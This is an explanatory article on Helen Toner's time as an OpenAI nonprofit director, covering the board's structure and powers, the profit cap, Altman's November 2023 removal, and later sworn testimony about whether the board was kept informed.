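# Helen Toner on the OpenAI board, 2021 to 2023

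## What OpenAI's board was for and how Toner came to join it

Helen Toner is an Australian researcher who works on AI policy at Georgetown University in Washington. From September 2021 to November 2023 she was also a director of OpenAI, Inc., the charity that controlled the company behind ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023 she and three other directors voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Their stated reason, quoted by Fan and Nguyen in a Harvard law journal, was that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Altman returned within days, after virtually all of the company's employees supported him, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general. Toner left the board as part of the deal that brought him back.

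OpenAI was controlled by a nonprofit, which had no shareholders. The nonprofit's directors chose one another and owed their loyalty to the purpose stated in its founding documents. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, and a board that dismisses a popular chief executive has to answer to them.

### A charity on top of a company

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation that issued no stock. Its certificate of incorporation, which accompanies OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity registry, committed it to funding AI research and development for the public's benefit and ruled out "the private gain of any person". OpenAI later restated its purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", as quoted in *Not for Private Gain* (2025),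 an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

People at OpenAI call this purpose the mission, and it gave the directors an unusual job. Building AGI was one way to serve the mission, but a director could in principle conclude that the mission required OpenAI to slow down or give up the race. In its charter, a public statement of its principles, OpenAI even committed to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project was safety-conscious, had compatible values, and came close to AGI first.

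OpenAI raised about $130 million in donations as a nonprofit, far less than it needed as its use of computing power grew. OpenAI told the attorney general that GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier. To raise more money, the board had created a subsidiary in March 2019, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money and offer employees something like shares. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company, because investors and employees could earn only up to a fixed limit and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit.

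The nonprofit controlled the company through a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners share in the returns without running it. The nonprofit acted as general partner through a small company that it wholly owned, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. Investors and employees were limited partners, and the agreements they signed put the company's duty to the charter first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. OpenAI also allowed only a minority of directors to hold a financial stake at any one time, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

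The new company then took over the charity's employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property, according to a federal judge's January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* in *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn toward profit. OpenAI maintains that the charity received fair value in return, through a capped stake that an independent valuer had priced. The charity stopped doing the research itself and instead governed the company that did it.

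In May 2023, six months before Toner left the board, Altman described OpenAI's structure as a set of safeguards in *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate*. He wrote that the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors", that a majority of the board was independent, and that independent directors "do not hold equity in OpenAI". He also wrote, in a line that *Not for Private Gain* quotes, that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern".

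The directors were also responsible for deciding when OpenAI had reached AGI. This mattered commercially because Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had licences that covered only technology short of AGI, as the press article *Non-profit motives* explains. If the board had decided that OpenAI had reached AGI, Microsoft would have had no access to the technology that followed. Few boards have held such power over their main source of money. The definition of AGI that the directors had to apply ("most economically valuable work") also left plenty of room for judgement.

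### How the profit cap worked

For example, an investor who puts in $1 billion with returns capped at 20 times the investment can get back at most $20 billion, however well the company does. If the stake would otherwise have returned $50 billion, the remaining $30 billion goes to the nonprofit.

Those were Microsoft's actual terms in 2019. The *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* sets them out among the facts that neither side disputed, together with the terms of two later rounds:

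| Date | Microsoft's investment | Most it could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion at first | 6 |

The falling multiples match what OpenAI had promised in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and expected lower limits for later investors. Two other terms made the cap weaker than the simple example suggests. The $60 billion limit was to grow by 20 percent a year from January 2025, which would double it in about four years. An OpenAI witness also testified in a deposition that the company's total cap was "north of $250 billion", and that investors and employees had to reach it before the nonprofit shared in the residual. In the example, then, the nonprofit would receive the $30 billion only after everyone else had received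 their capped returns, although it also had its own capped stake. Press reports valued the entire company at about $80 billion in November 2023, so in Toner's years the nonprofit controlled the company but any residual was a distant prospect.

Even the nonprofit's control of OpenAI was less settled than Altman's testimony suggests, when he presented it to the Senate as a safeguard in May 2023. In February 2022, five months after Toner's appointment, he had shared restructuring plans with Microsoft that aimed, among other things, to remove the nonprofit "from formal control". The stated reason was "private benefit risk", the danger under charity law that a charity's activities end up enriching private persons. This was a reasonable legal concern, and the nonprofit ultimately kept control.

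### What the directors could do

OpenAI's bylaws of January 2016 made the directors its only "members", the nonprofit counterpart of shareholders. Each director was a member for as long as they served on the board. Only the members, and therefore only the directors, could elect or remove a director or amend the bylaws.

A simple majority of the members could remove a fellow director without cause by signing a written decision, with no meeting or notice. The board could also dismiss any officer, including the chief executive, with or without cause, subject to the officer's contract. That procedure was slower, because a special meeting required at least 48 hours' notice to every director, and a written decision without a meeting required every director's consent.

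A chief executive with a seat on the board would therefore normally learn of a vote on his job beforehand, or be able to block a written one. A majority, acting as members, could get round this by first removing him and any likely ally from the board. The remaining directors could then sign the dismissal unanimously. The events of November 2023 fit that pattern. The directors removed both Altman and Brockman, the chairman, from the board, and Brockman said they had acted without his knowledge. The exact text of the bylaws in force by then is uncertain. The 2016 version allows at most seven directors, but OpenAI listed eight in March 2019, so the members had presumably amended it.

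In a November 2015 email to Musk, which OpenAI later published, Altman planned a clause requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. The bylaws that OpenAI adopted about six weeks later have no such clause. The directors could still have stopped a release under their general authority over everything the corporation did, but those bylaws did not require management to submit releases to them.

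Investors had no formal way to overrule the board. Microsoft put in billions and got no seat, and the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* explains that this was by design. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say over Sam Altman* concluded that the board was "answerable only to itself". That was close to the truth day to day, but it goes slightly too far, since the attorneys general of Delaware and California could enforce the directors' duty to the charity's purpose.

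The board's oversight also had practical limits. The outside directors had other jobs. Toner worked at Georgetown, and Adam D'Angelo ran Quora, the question-and-answer website. The bylaws required only one board meeting a year. Every director had the right to inspect the corporation's books and records, and state law protected directors who relied in good faith on what officers reported. Both provisions depend on management's reports being broadly complete. Directors would not ask for a document they did not know existed, and the person best placed to mention it was usually Altman or someone who worked for him. Former directors testified at the 2026 trial that his resistance to oversight was among their reasons for removing him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

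The board also had no power over the people who built the models, except through their wish to keep working there. Although a few directors' signatures were enough to dismiss a chief executive, the board could not make the staff accept the decision.

### The appointment of September 2021

Toner was born in Melbourne in 1992 and studied chemical engineering there. As a student she came across effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. She then worked at GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation that developed alongside it. At Open Philanthropy she advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI. In 2017 she recommended a $1.5 million grant to the law school of the University of California, Los Angeles, for work on the governance of advanced AI. She spent nine months of 2018 in Beijing,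 learning Chinese and studying AI and defence as an affiliate of an Oxford research centre.

In January 2019 Toner became director of strategy at Georgetown's new Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group that advises policymakers on AI and national security. Open Philanthropy had paid for the center's creation with a five-year, $55 million grant.

OpenAI (2021) announced Toner's appointment on 8 September 2021 and presented it as a step toward safe and responsible deployment. It cited her knowledge of China's AI sector and a recent CSET paper in which she and a co-author called for new ways of testing AI models and for countries to share information about AI accidents. Brockman praised her "deep thinking around the long-term risks and effects of AI". Altman said that she brought an understanding of AI around the world "with an emphasis on safety". Toner said she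 believed strongly in OpenAI's aim of building AI for everyone's benefit, and that it had produced some of the research and products that most excited her. Praise is standard in such announcements, but this one shows that OpenAI's leaders knew they were appointing a specialist in policy and risk and said so publicly.

Who proposed her is less well documented, as OpenAI named neither a sponsor nor a predecessor. The usual account, which goes back to a November 2023 article in the *Australian Financial Review*, is that Holden Karnofsky invited her to take over his place. This is consistent with their history, since Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, where Toner had worked. According to Loeber's *A timeline of the OpenAI board*, he joined the board in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. He was still a director in March 2019. But "his place" is a loose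 expression, because the 2016 bylaws reserved no seat for Open Philanthropy or any other donor. Whoever suggested Toner, the sitting directors had to elect her.

With her the board had nine members. Altman, Brockman (then also chief technology officer) and Sutskever (chief scientist) worked for OpenAI. The six who did not were:

- Toner
- D'Angelo
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur
- Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn
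- Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink
- Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman from Texas, who had joined that May

All of them except Toner and Hurd appear on the list of directors that OpenAI published in 2019. Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd stayed until 2023, according to a news article that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted. On paper, a clear majority of the board came from outside the company, though some of these directors had ties to it or its founders. Hoffman's charitable foundation was one of the first investors in the capped-profit company, so his independence depends on whether one treats the foundation's stake as his. Zilis had no job at OpenAI, but she worked for a co-founder who had left its board in 2018 after a falling-out.

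The recapitalization of 28 October 2025 removed the profit cap. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent of the ordinary stock of OpenAI Group, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI's *Our structure* values that stake at about $130 billion. The Foundation still appoints the company's directors and can replace them, but dismissing the chief executive now takes two thirds of the directors who are not employees, according to an analysis by Musk's expert witness David Schizer, summarised in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026).

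## How the former directors, Altman and others explain the breakdown

For six months after Altman's removal, hardly anyone involved explained it in detail. Toner gave a newspaper interview in December 2023 but declined to discuss specifics during an ongoing investigation. She gave her fullest account on 28 May 2024, in an interview for The TED AI Show podcast titled *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*. Two days earlier, she and McCauley had published an essay in The Economist arguing that AI companies cannot govern themselves. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined OpenAI's board when Altman returned, replied in the same magazine.

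These statements come from interested parties, who chose what to include and omit. Toner was also not free to tell everything. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, a 2025 podcast, she said she still owed OpenAI confidentiality about board discussions and that small differences between her statements could cause problems in a lawsuit. She added that she was not holding back any darker secret, only a lot of "almost like boring detail".

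Sworn testimony came later, when lawyers took depositions for *Musk v. Altman* in 2025. TechYes' *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026) reported that the court unsealed excerpts in January 2026, including parts of Toner's and McCauley's depositions. A jury in Oakland heard some of the same witnesses that spring. Testimony under oath deserves more weight than a podcast, but lawyers chose the questions. Musk's side wanted to use the removal to show that Altman was dishonest, and OpenAI's side wanted to show that the board had been careless. Sutskever, deposed on 1 October 2025, still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought that the company was probably paying his lawyers. He nonetheless said things that hurt both Altman and the board that removed him, so his testimony is hard to dismiss as partisan.

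The trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did not settle who was right about the board. An advisory jury of nine deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding on 18 May 2026 and dismissed his claims.

### A board that cannot believe its chief executive

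Toner argues that directors depend on management for information. If they cannot believe the chief executive, they cannot tell whether the company is serving the mission, and so do not know when to use their legal powers. She called this "a completely unworkable place to be in as a board".

McCauley reached the same conclusion after a longer time on the board. She had joined in November 2018, "cautiously optimistic" about a structure meant to resist pressure from investors. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that, in a video deposition shown to the jury, she said that by the time of Altman's removal she had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She was concerned about resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from OpenAI's senior leaders.

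David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofit governance, testified that a board cannot accept a chief executive's false statement about a safety review even if the product turns out to be safe. Schizer, who charged $1,500 an hour, worked from facts that Musk's lawyer asked him to assume, so his testimony supports the principle but is not evidence of whether Altman misled anyone.

The directors had attributed their decision to "a pattern of behavior", and Toner said in video testimony quoted by Fortune (2026) that there was "no one single cause". Her examples on The TED AI Show were the launch of ChatGPT, the ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund, information about safety processes, and an attempt to push her off the board after she co-wrote a research paper. She said that Altman could always offer an innocent-sounding explanation for any one of them, but that after years of this, all four directors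 who voted to remove him had stopped believing him.

A run of innocent misunderstandings becomes less likely as it gets longer, so an alleged pattern of deceit is hard to rebut one incident at a time. But each incident must still be some evidence of deceit, since a dozen harmless omissions do not add up to a lie. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, written before the depositions became public, found most of her examples either minor or unproven. On ChatGPT, for instance, it accepted her facts but asked whether the board had ever told Altman that it expected to hear about such launches; if there was no rule or clear expectation, his silence is weak evidence of deceit.

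To explain why the directors did not set rules or give Altman a warning, Toner said that they had been trying to build better procedures when, mostly in October 2023, two executives told them that they could not trust Altman. The executives described a toxic atmosphere and sent screenshots. They also said that they did not believe he could or would change, and if they were right, feedback was pointless. Toner said that the executives had since tried to play down these conversations, which she remembered as very serious.

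Their warnings also help explain the directors' secrecy. The directors expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them once he suspected anything, so they told almost nobody except their lawyers. Sutskever similarly said he kept his memo about Altman from him because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

The former directors made a broader claim in The Economist, writing that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" (quoted in Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Distrust of Altman does not establish this, since a charity with no investors can also have an untruthful chief executive. Events after the vote are better evidence. Toner said that some employees who wanted Altman back were about to make a lot of money in a planned share sale, although she also mentioned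 loyalty to colleagues, worry about jobs and fear of retaliation.

Altman has accepted part of this. He once said on a podcast that the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called that a kind of governance failure. When the remark came up at the trial, California Insider reported, he added, in answer to OpenAI's lawyer, that the outgoing board had fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors.

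### Altman's answer and the WilmerHale review

In a brief public reply to Toner's interview, Altman said he "respectfully, but very significantly" disagreed with her recollection of events. Under cross-examination in May 2026, he acknowledged that people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, according to Bloomberg Government. He told the jury he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*), and he denied fostering a "toxic culture of lying" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

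These general denials would not carry much weight alone, and the main support for Altman's side is an outside review. OpenAI (2023) announced that Taylor and Summers, sitting as a special committee of the new board, had interviewed several law firms and chosen WilmerHale. The firm started on 8 December 2023, reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board. Gerut (2024) described the new board as trying "to close the door on a tumultuous chapter" when OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024.

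WilmerHale found that the old board removed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development, finances or statements to investors. It found that the board's public statement of 17 November accurately gave its decision and reasons, that the board acted within its "broad discretion", and that it believed removing Altman would ease management problems. But it also found that the directors hurried, gave key stakeholders no notice, made no full inquiry, did not let Altman respond to their concerns, and did not foresee that removing him would destabilise the company. WilmerHale also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

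Toner agrees with much of this. She told the Wall Street Journal that the decision was about trust and not AI safety, according to *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023). In 2025 she also said it was "totally false" that a research breakthrough known as Q* had prompted the decision. Both statements are compatible with her complaint about safety processes. She argued that the board could not judge how well those processes worked if Altman described them inaccurately, not that a particular model was dangerous. McCauley's reason for urgency was that the stakes "were going to get a lot higher".

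People have read too much into the phrase "did not mandate removal". *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview* suggests that "mandate" probably meant "legally require". Together with the finding about discretion, that reading means the directors were free to dismiss Altman but had no duty to do so. OpenAI's summary leaves open whether dismissing him was wise, and it doesn't explain what he did, or failed to do, to lose their trust.

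Even so, the review is awkward for the former directors. WilmerHale saw far more documents than any journalist had, and the committee overseeing the review concluded that Altman should stay. Taylor and Summers pointed out that the old board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve. Taylor announced that "we" had reached the conclusion unanimously. If he meant the whole board, that included D'Angelo, who had voted to remove Altman four months earlier. One can object that by then everyone knew how much damage dismissing Altman might do, so the decision to keep him does not amount to a finding that he had been candid.

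The former directors objected in The Economist that OpenAI had given few specifics to justify its conclusion and had not released the investigation report to employees, the press or the public. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview* argues in response that companies rarely publish internal investigations, and that the November board had itself explained very little. There may also have been no report to release. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker article from April 2026, reported that the investigation never produced a written one. OpenAI's summary mentions briefings to the special committee, which is consistent with that account but does not prove it. If the findings were only delivered orally, outsiders cannot check the summary against a fuller text.

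### The case against the board's own conduct

Sutskever had thought about Altman's removal for at least a year before he voted for it. He later signed the employees' letter asking for Altman's return, and testified that he did so to keep OpenAI from being destroyed. When asked in his deposition whether the process had been correct, he said it "was rushed" because the board was inexperienced "in board matters".

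He also criticized his own handling of the evidence. Most of the screenshots in his memo came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. It "didn't occur" to him to check her account with the other people the memo named, and he recalled no discussion among the directors about doing so. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

That supports WilmerHale's finding that the directors acted without a full inquiry. Toner remembers several weeks of intensive discussion, which is consistent with the finding because directors can deliberate at length about evidence they have not tested. As a result, they had little to show employees and investors when they had to persuade them after the vote. Secrecy may explain why they could not interview widely, but it does not explain why they had no fuller statement ready. None of this defends Altman's conduct, which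 Sutskever still described at the trial as "not conducive to any grand goal", 97.9 WEVE reported.

OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy pressed a different criticism, that Toner was remote from the company. Under Eddy's questioning, Sutskever said that he had not talked with Toner often in 2023, that she attended board meetings in person only some of the time, and that he believed she lived in Washington for at least part of her tenure. He said that Toner and McCauley seemed to have "some familiarity" with OpenAI's operations, but he found it hard to judge how much. Such distance is normal for outside directors, but it matters more here because it left them dependent on a few insiders, first Altman and then his critics.

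Eddy also asked about Anthropic, a rival AI company run by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei. Sutskever testified that, on the weekend after the removal, the directors heard a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know who made the first approach, but recalled Toner as the most supportive director. The talks ended very quickly.

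Toner denied this publicly. "I wasn't the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen," she wrote, in a post quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*, and she disputed that any of the other directors had supported a merger. Her recollection of the call conflicts with Sutskever's. Even if his is accurate, support for a merger in the middle of a crisis would not show that she had voted against Altman to benefit Anthropic, and a former employer's marriage is even weaker evidence of that motive.

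Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, instead blamed the directors' ideology, writing that their "religion of 'effective altruism'" and its misapplication could have delayed the benefits of AI. Toner replied that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company and that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". WilmerHale's finding that the decision did not arise from concerns about the pace of development supports her account.

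### Could OpenAI's destruction serve the mission?

One remark from that weekend damaged Toner's reputation more than any of these arguments. Sutskever described a meeting at which executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. He recalled that Toner said it would be consistent, and that she put it "even more directly than that".

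Toner said she was responding to an OpenAI lawyer, who had told her that the company might collapse and that she would breach her fiduciary duties, the legal duties of a director, unless she resigned at once. She called this an intimidation tactic. According to The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*, she reasoned that the for-profit company was not "by definition" necessary to the nonprofit's mission. The two accounts differ on who was pressing her, though a lawyer may have spoken at the executives' meeting.

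Toner's point that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission follows from the mission's wording, which is about humanity and treats OpenAI as a means. A board that could never accept the company's failure would have had to put the company ahead of the mission whenever the two conflicted. The executives believed the mission could not be achieved unless OpenAI survived. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying the company would be consistent with the mission, but at that moment his answer was "definitely 'No'". So he and Toner disagreed less about the principle than about whether it applied that weekend. Toner has said that the directors did not want OpenAI to fall apart and that they removed Altman to strengthen it. Her remark is better read as a refusal to treat the company's survival as decisive than as a wish to see it fail, but executives who feared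 losing the company had little reason to read it that way.

### The two questions of fact

Much of the disagreement depends on what Altman told the board. If he misstated or withheld information the directors needed, they had good reason to distrust him, however badly they handled his removal. If he only left out matters nobody had asked about, the pattern looks more like poor communication. The accounts also differ on why the board's membership became a fight in 2023. Toner says Altman lied to other directors to get her off the board. Altman disputes her recollection, and Sutskever testified that he had at one point supported removing her.

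## Whether the board was told what it needed to know

When Toner gave her podcast interview in 2024, the public had little beyond her word for most of her claims. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, found most of her examples minor or unproven but acknowledged that several could become a "smoking gun" if further evidence came out. The depositions of 2025 and the trial of 2026 have since supplied some further evidence about five incidents between late 2022 and autumn 2023 in which, according to the former directors, Altman left something out or said something untrue.

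### ChatGPT's release in November 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 without telling the directors beforehand. Toner testified that they learned of it from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). She saw screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things", as quoted in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle over OpenAI* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She took the lack of notice as a sign that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

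Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about OpenAI carrying out a launch on that scale without telling the board. It was the first concern about Altman that she raised inside OpenAI. Zilis was not a neutral witness, since she is close to Musk and his lawyers represented her. Robertson and colleagues noticed that her answers on the stand often differed slightly from her deposition. But she and Toner agree on this point, and she was friendly enough with Altman to send him a message of support when he lost his job.

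Altman does not seem to dispute that the directors had no notice. In an interview after Toner's, he described ChatGPT as a low-key research release of a kind of model that OpenAI had already offered for about eight months, and said he had "talked a lot with our board about a release plan". The evidence supports much of this. Employees who bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week guessed 100,000 at most. By Toner's own testimony, the directors had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 that summer, so they already knew about a stronger model than the one released to the public in November. Some of OpenAI's safety staff did not notice the launch either, which is consistent with a "low-key" release but also raises some concern about how OpenAI handled releases.

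Zilis's testimony only partly answers the LessWrong evaluation's question of whether Altman had broken a clear expectation. The directors complained after the launch, but this does not prove they had asked for notice beforehand. After that, though, Altman knew they wanted to hear about such things, so his later silences are harder to excuse as a misjudgement of what would interest them.

### Three enhancements to GPT-4

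OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint committee, the deployment safety board, that reviewed models and new features before release. It was separate from the nonprofit board, whose directors depended largely on management to tell them what the committee had decided.

Toner testified that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to establish that one was safe. She said the committee's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. To judge whether the process worked, a director therefore needed to know what the committee had examined and what it had concluded.

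In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the deployment safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. Toner later found that the safety board had approved only one.

In 2024 Toner said only that Altman gave the directors inaccurate information about safety processes "on multiple occasions". The LessWrong evaluation said this could be serious but noted that she had provided no details. McCauley has since confirmed under oath that Altman's statement about the three enhancements was a factor in his removal, as quoted in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026). She did so by answering yes to a lawyer's wording of the allegation. Her answer is good evidence that the directors believed the allegation at the time,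 but weaker evidence of exactly what Altman said.

Of the five incidents, this one bears most directly on the directors' job, because they could not ask for a missing review if they thought it had already happened. Altman may have misremembered, or someone may have misinformed him, and he does not appear to have answered this allegation specifically. The committee's approvals and the minutes of the directors' meeting would probably settle most of the question.

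### The GPT-4 test in India

Also in 2022, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the deployment safety board had approved it. Warren and Trahan, two members of the US Congress, wrote to Altman that Microsoft first denied the test, then acknowledged it after a former OpenAI employee reported it. Rosie Campbell, who used to work at OpenAI, described the same test at the trial, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She thought the model posed little risk but that the precedent mattered.

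The directors heard about the test by chance. According to a New Yorker investigation quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #16*, an employee took McCauley aside as she was leaving a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Windows Central, citing the Wall Street Journal, gives the same sequence of events without naming the director. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the New Yorker that the breach was "kind of completely ignored".

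The evidence that the test happened is strong, and Microsoft ran it. Altman's part is less clear. Zvi writes in *OpenAI #12* that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch, while the other accounts fault him only for keeping quiet. It is also unclear when Altman learned of the test. An employee knew about it by the time of the meeting, so Altman probably did too, but nobody has shown this publicly.

McCauley confirmed under oath that Altman's failure to disclose the India test was another factor in his removal. The LessWrong evaluation did not consider the test because Toner had not mentioned it on the podcast. Not telling the board about the test is more troubling than not telling it about ChatGPT. ChatGPT was a modest product launch that turned out to be enormous, but in the India test, one of the two companies behind a safety procedure bypassed it.

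### Who owned the OpenAI Startup Fund

The OpenAI Startup Fund invested in young companies under OpenAI's name, but Altman legally owned it. Toner said in her deposition that the directors found this out after Adam D'Angelo went to a dinner where founders and investors asked him how the fund worked and whether it conflicted with the interests of OpenAI's investors. He emailed the board and, she recalled, perhaps a few other executives to ask. In the exchange that followed, the directors learned that Altman was the owner.

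Toner described two concerns. One was fairness to OpenAI's investors, because OpenAI was contributing to the fund and lending engineers' time to the companies in it, and the benefits might go elsewhere. The other was that Altman had not disclosed a financial stake while sitting on the board as a "supposedly independent" director. She used "independent" to mean having no financial interest in OpenAI. Altman ran the company, so he was never independent in the stricter sense.

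OpenAI denies there was any such stake. It said in February 2024 that putting the fund in Altman's name had been the easiest way to start quickly, and that it had always meant the arrangement to be temporary. It also said that he had no personal investment or financial interest in the fund. By April 2024 he no longer owned it. According to Zvi's summary of Hagey's account, Altman said the ownership was temporary and for tax reasons.

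The LessWrong evaluation gave this claim little weight. Altman had told the Senate "I have no equity in OpenAI", which was true as far as the author could tell, and the author found no public statement in which he denied having any financial interest. The author also thought OpenAI would be taking a big risk by lying about the fund during an investigation by the securities regulator. Toner may have been referring to things Altman told the board privately. If so, D'Angelo's email exchange might help show what Altman had and had not told them.

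Her deposition strengthens the claim that the directors had to discover the ownership for themselves. It does little to show that Altman stood to profit, because a person can own a fund on paper while its gains belong to others. Even on OpenAI's version, the directors needed to know about the ownership, because the nonprofit board was responsible for policing conflicts of interest and could hardly judge an arrangement it had never heard of. Whether Altman hid the ownership or just didn't think to mention it is still a matter of interpretation.

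### Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review

In 2023, as OpenAI prepared to release GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4, Altman told Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the deployment safety board did not need to review it. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, lawyers later asked Murati whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, and she answered "No."

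Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who headed the legal department. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* quotes her testimony that Kwon's account and Altman's were "not the same thing". Her testimony carries weight because she was not on the former directors' side. She had no vote on the removal, wanted Altman back, and signed the employees' letter before anyone else. Still, she called the difference a "misalignment", and Altman could have misunderstood Kwon or heard what he wanted to hear.

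Eddy, OpenAI's lawyer, found gaps in what the directors knew about this incident. She asked Sutskever whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the deployment safety board, and he did not know. He had not spoken to Kwon. He had once thought he knew whether Altman supported or opposed the review, but realised in hindsight that he had only heard about it secondhand. Zvi, who believes the directors were right to dismiss Altman, considers the decision to skip the review "not crazy" and objects only to the alleged lie about the lawyer's opinion.

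In this case Altman was speaking to an executive, not to the directors. McCauley testified that the directors saw screenshots of the exchange. The exchange matters to them as evidence of how honest he was inside the company, where they got most of their information.

| Incident | Allegation | Reply | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Altman gave the directors no notice | It was a low-key release of an existing kind of model | Strong on the lack of notice, weak on any broken rule |
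| Three enhancements, winter 2022 | He said all three had approval when only one did | General denials | Fairly strong, but his exact words are not public |
| India test, 2022 | He did not tell the directors about it | General denials | Strong on the test, moderate on what he knew |
| Startup Fund | He did not disclose that he owned it | Temporary ownership with no financial interest | Strong on the ownership, weak on personal gain |
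| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | He misreported legal advice to Murati | General denials | Strong that his account and Kwon's differed, moderate on a deliberate lie |

Zvi argues that either the directors had a duty to dismiss Altman or they are lying about what happened. But they could also be truthful about what they saw and mistaken about what Altman knew or meant. The public evidence does not rule that out, particularly for India and GPT-4 Turbo.

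### Sutskever, Murati and the 52-page memo

Toner testified that the removal began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about Altman. In 2024 Sutskever's lawyer had called claims that he approached the board "categorically false". Sutskever's own deposition resolves most of the wider disagreement. He said he had told the independent directors (Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo) that Altman lied and set executives against one another, and that he thought the appropriate action was "termination".

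Sutskever also had a personal grievance. According to Hagey, Altman had promised both him and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, that they could direct OpenAI's research. Sutskever testified that Altman told the two of them conflicting things about how the company would be run. He therefore had first-hand experience of the behaviour he complained about, but he had also lost out because of it.

After these conversations the directors asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots. He thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo. He put together a 52-page memo and opened it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it to the three directors in a form that would disappear, because he was afraid it would leak. He also sent the board a similar memo about Greg Brockman.

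Murati, the source of most of the screenshots, had been complaining about Altman for at least a year. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a document dated 30 September 2022, which she apparently shared with him. In it, she wrote that "constant panic" over projects and goals was causing chaos, and asked him to bring his concerns to her directly. She stood by those criticisms under oath. When lawyers asked whether Altman had been candid and honest with her by autumn 2023, she said "not always". She agreed that he had undermined her and pitted executives against one another.

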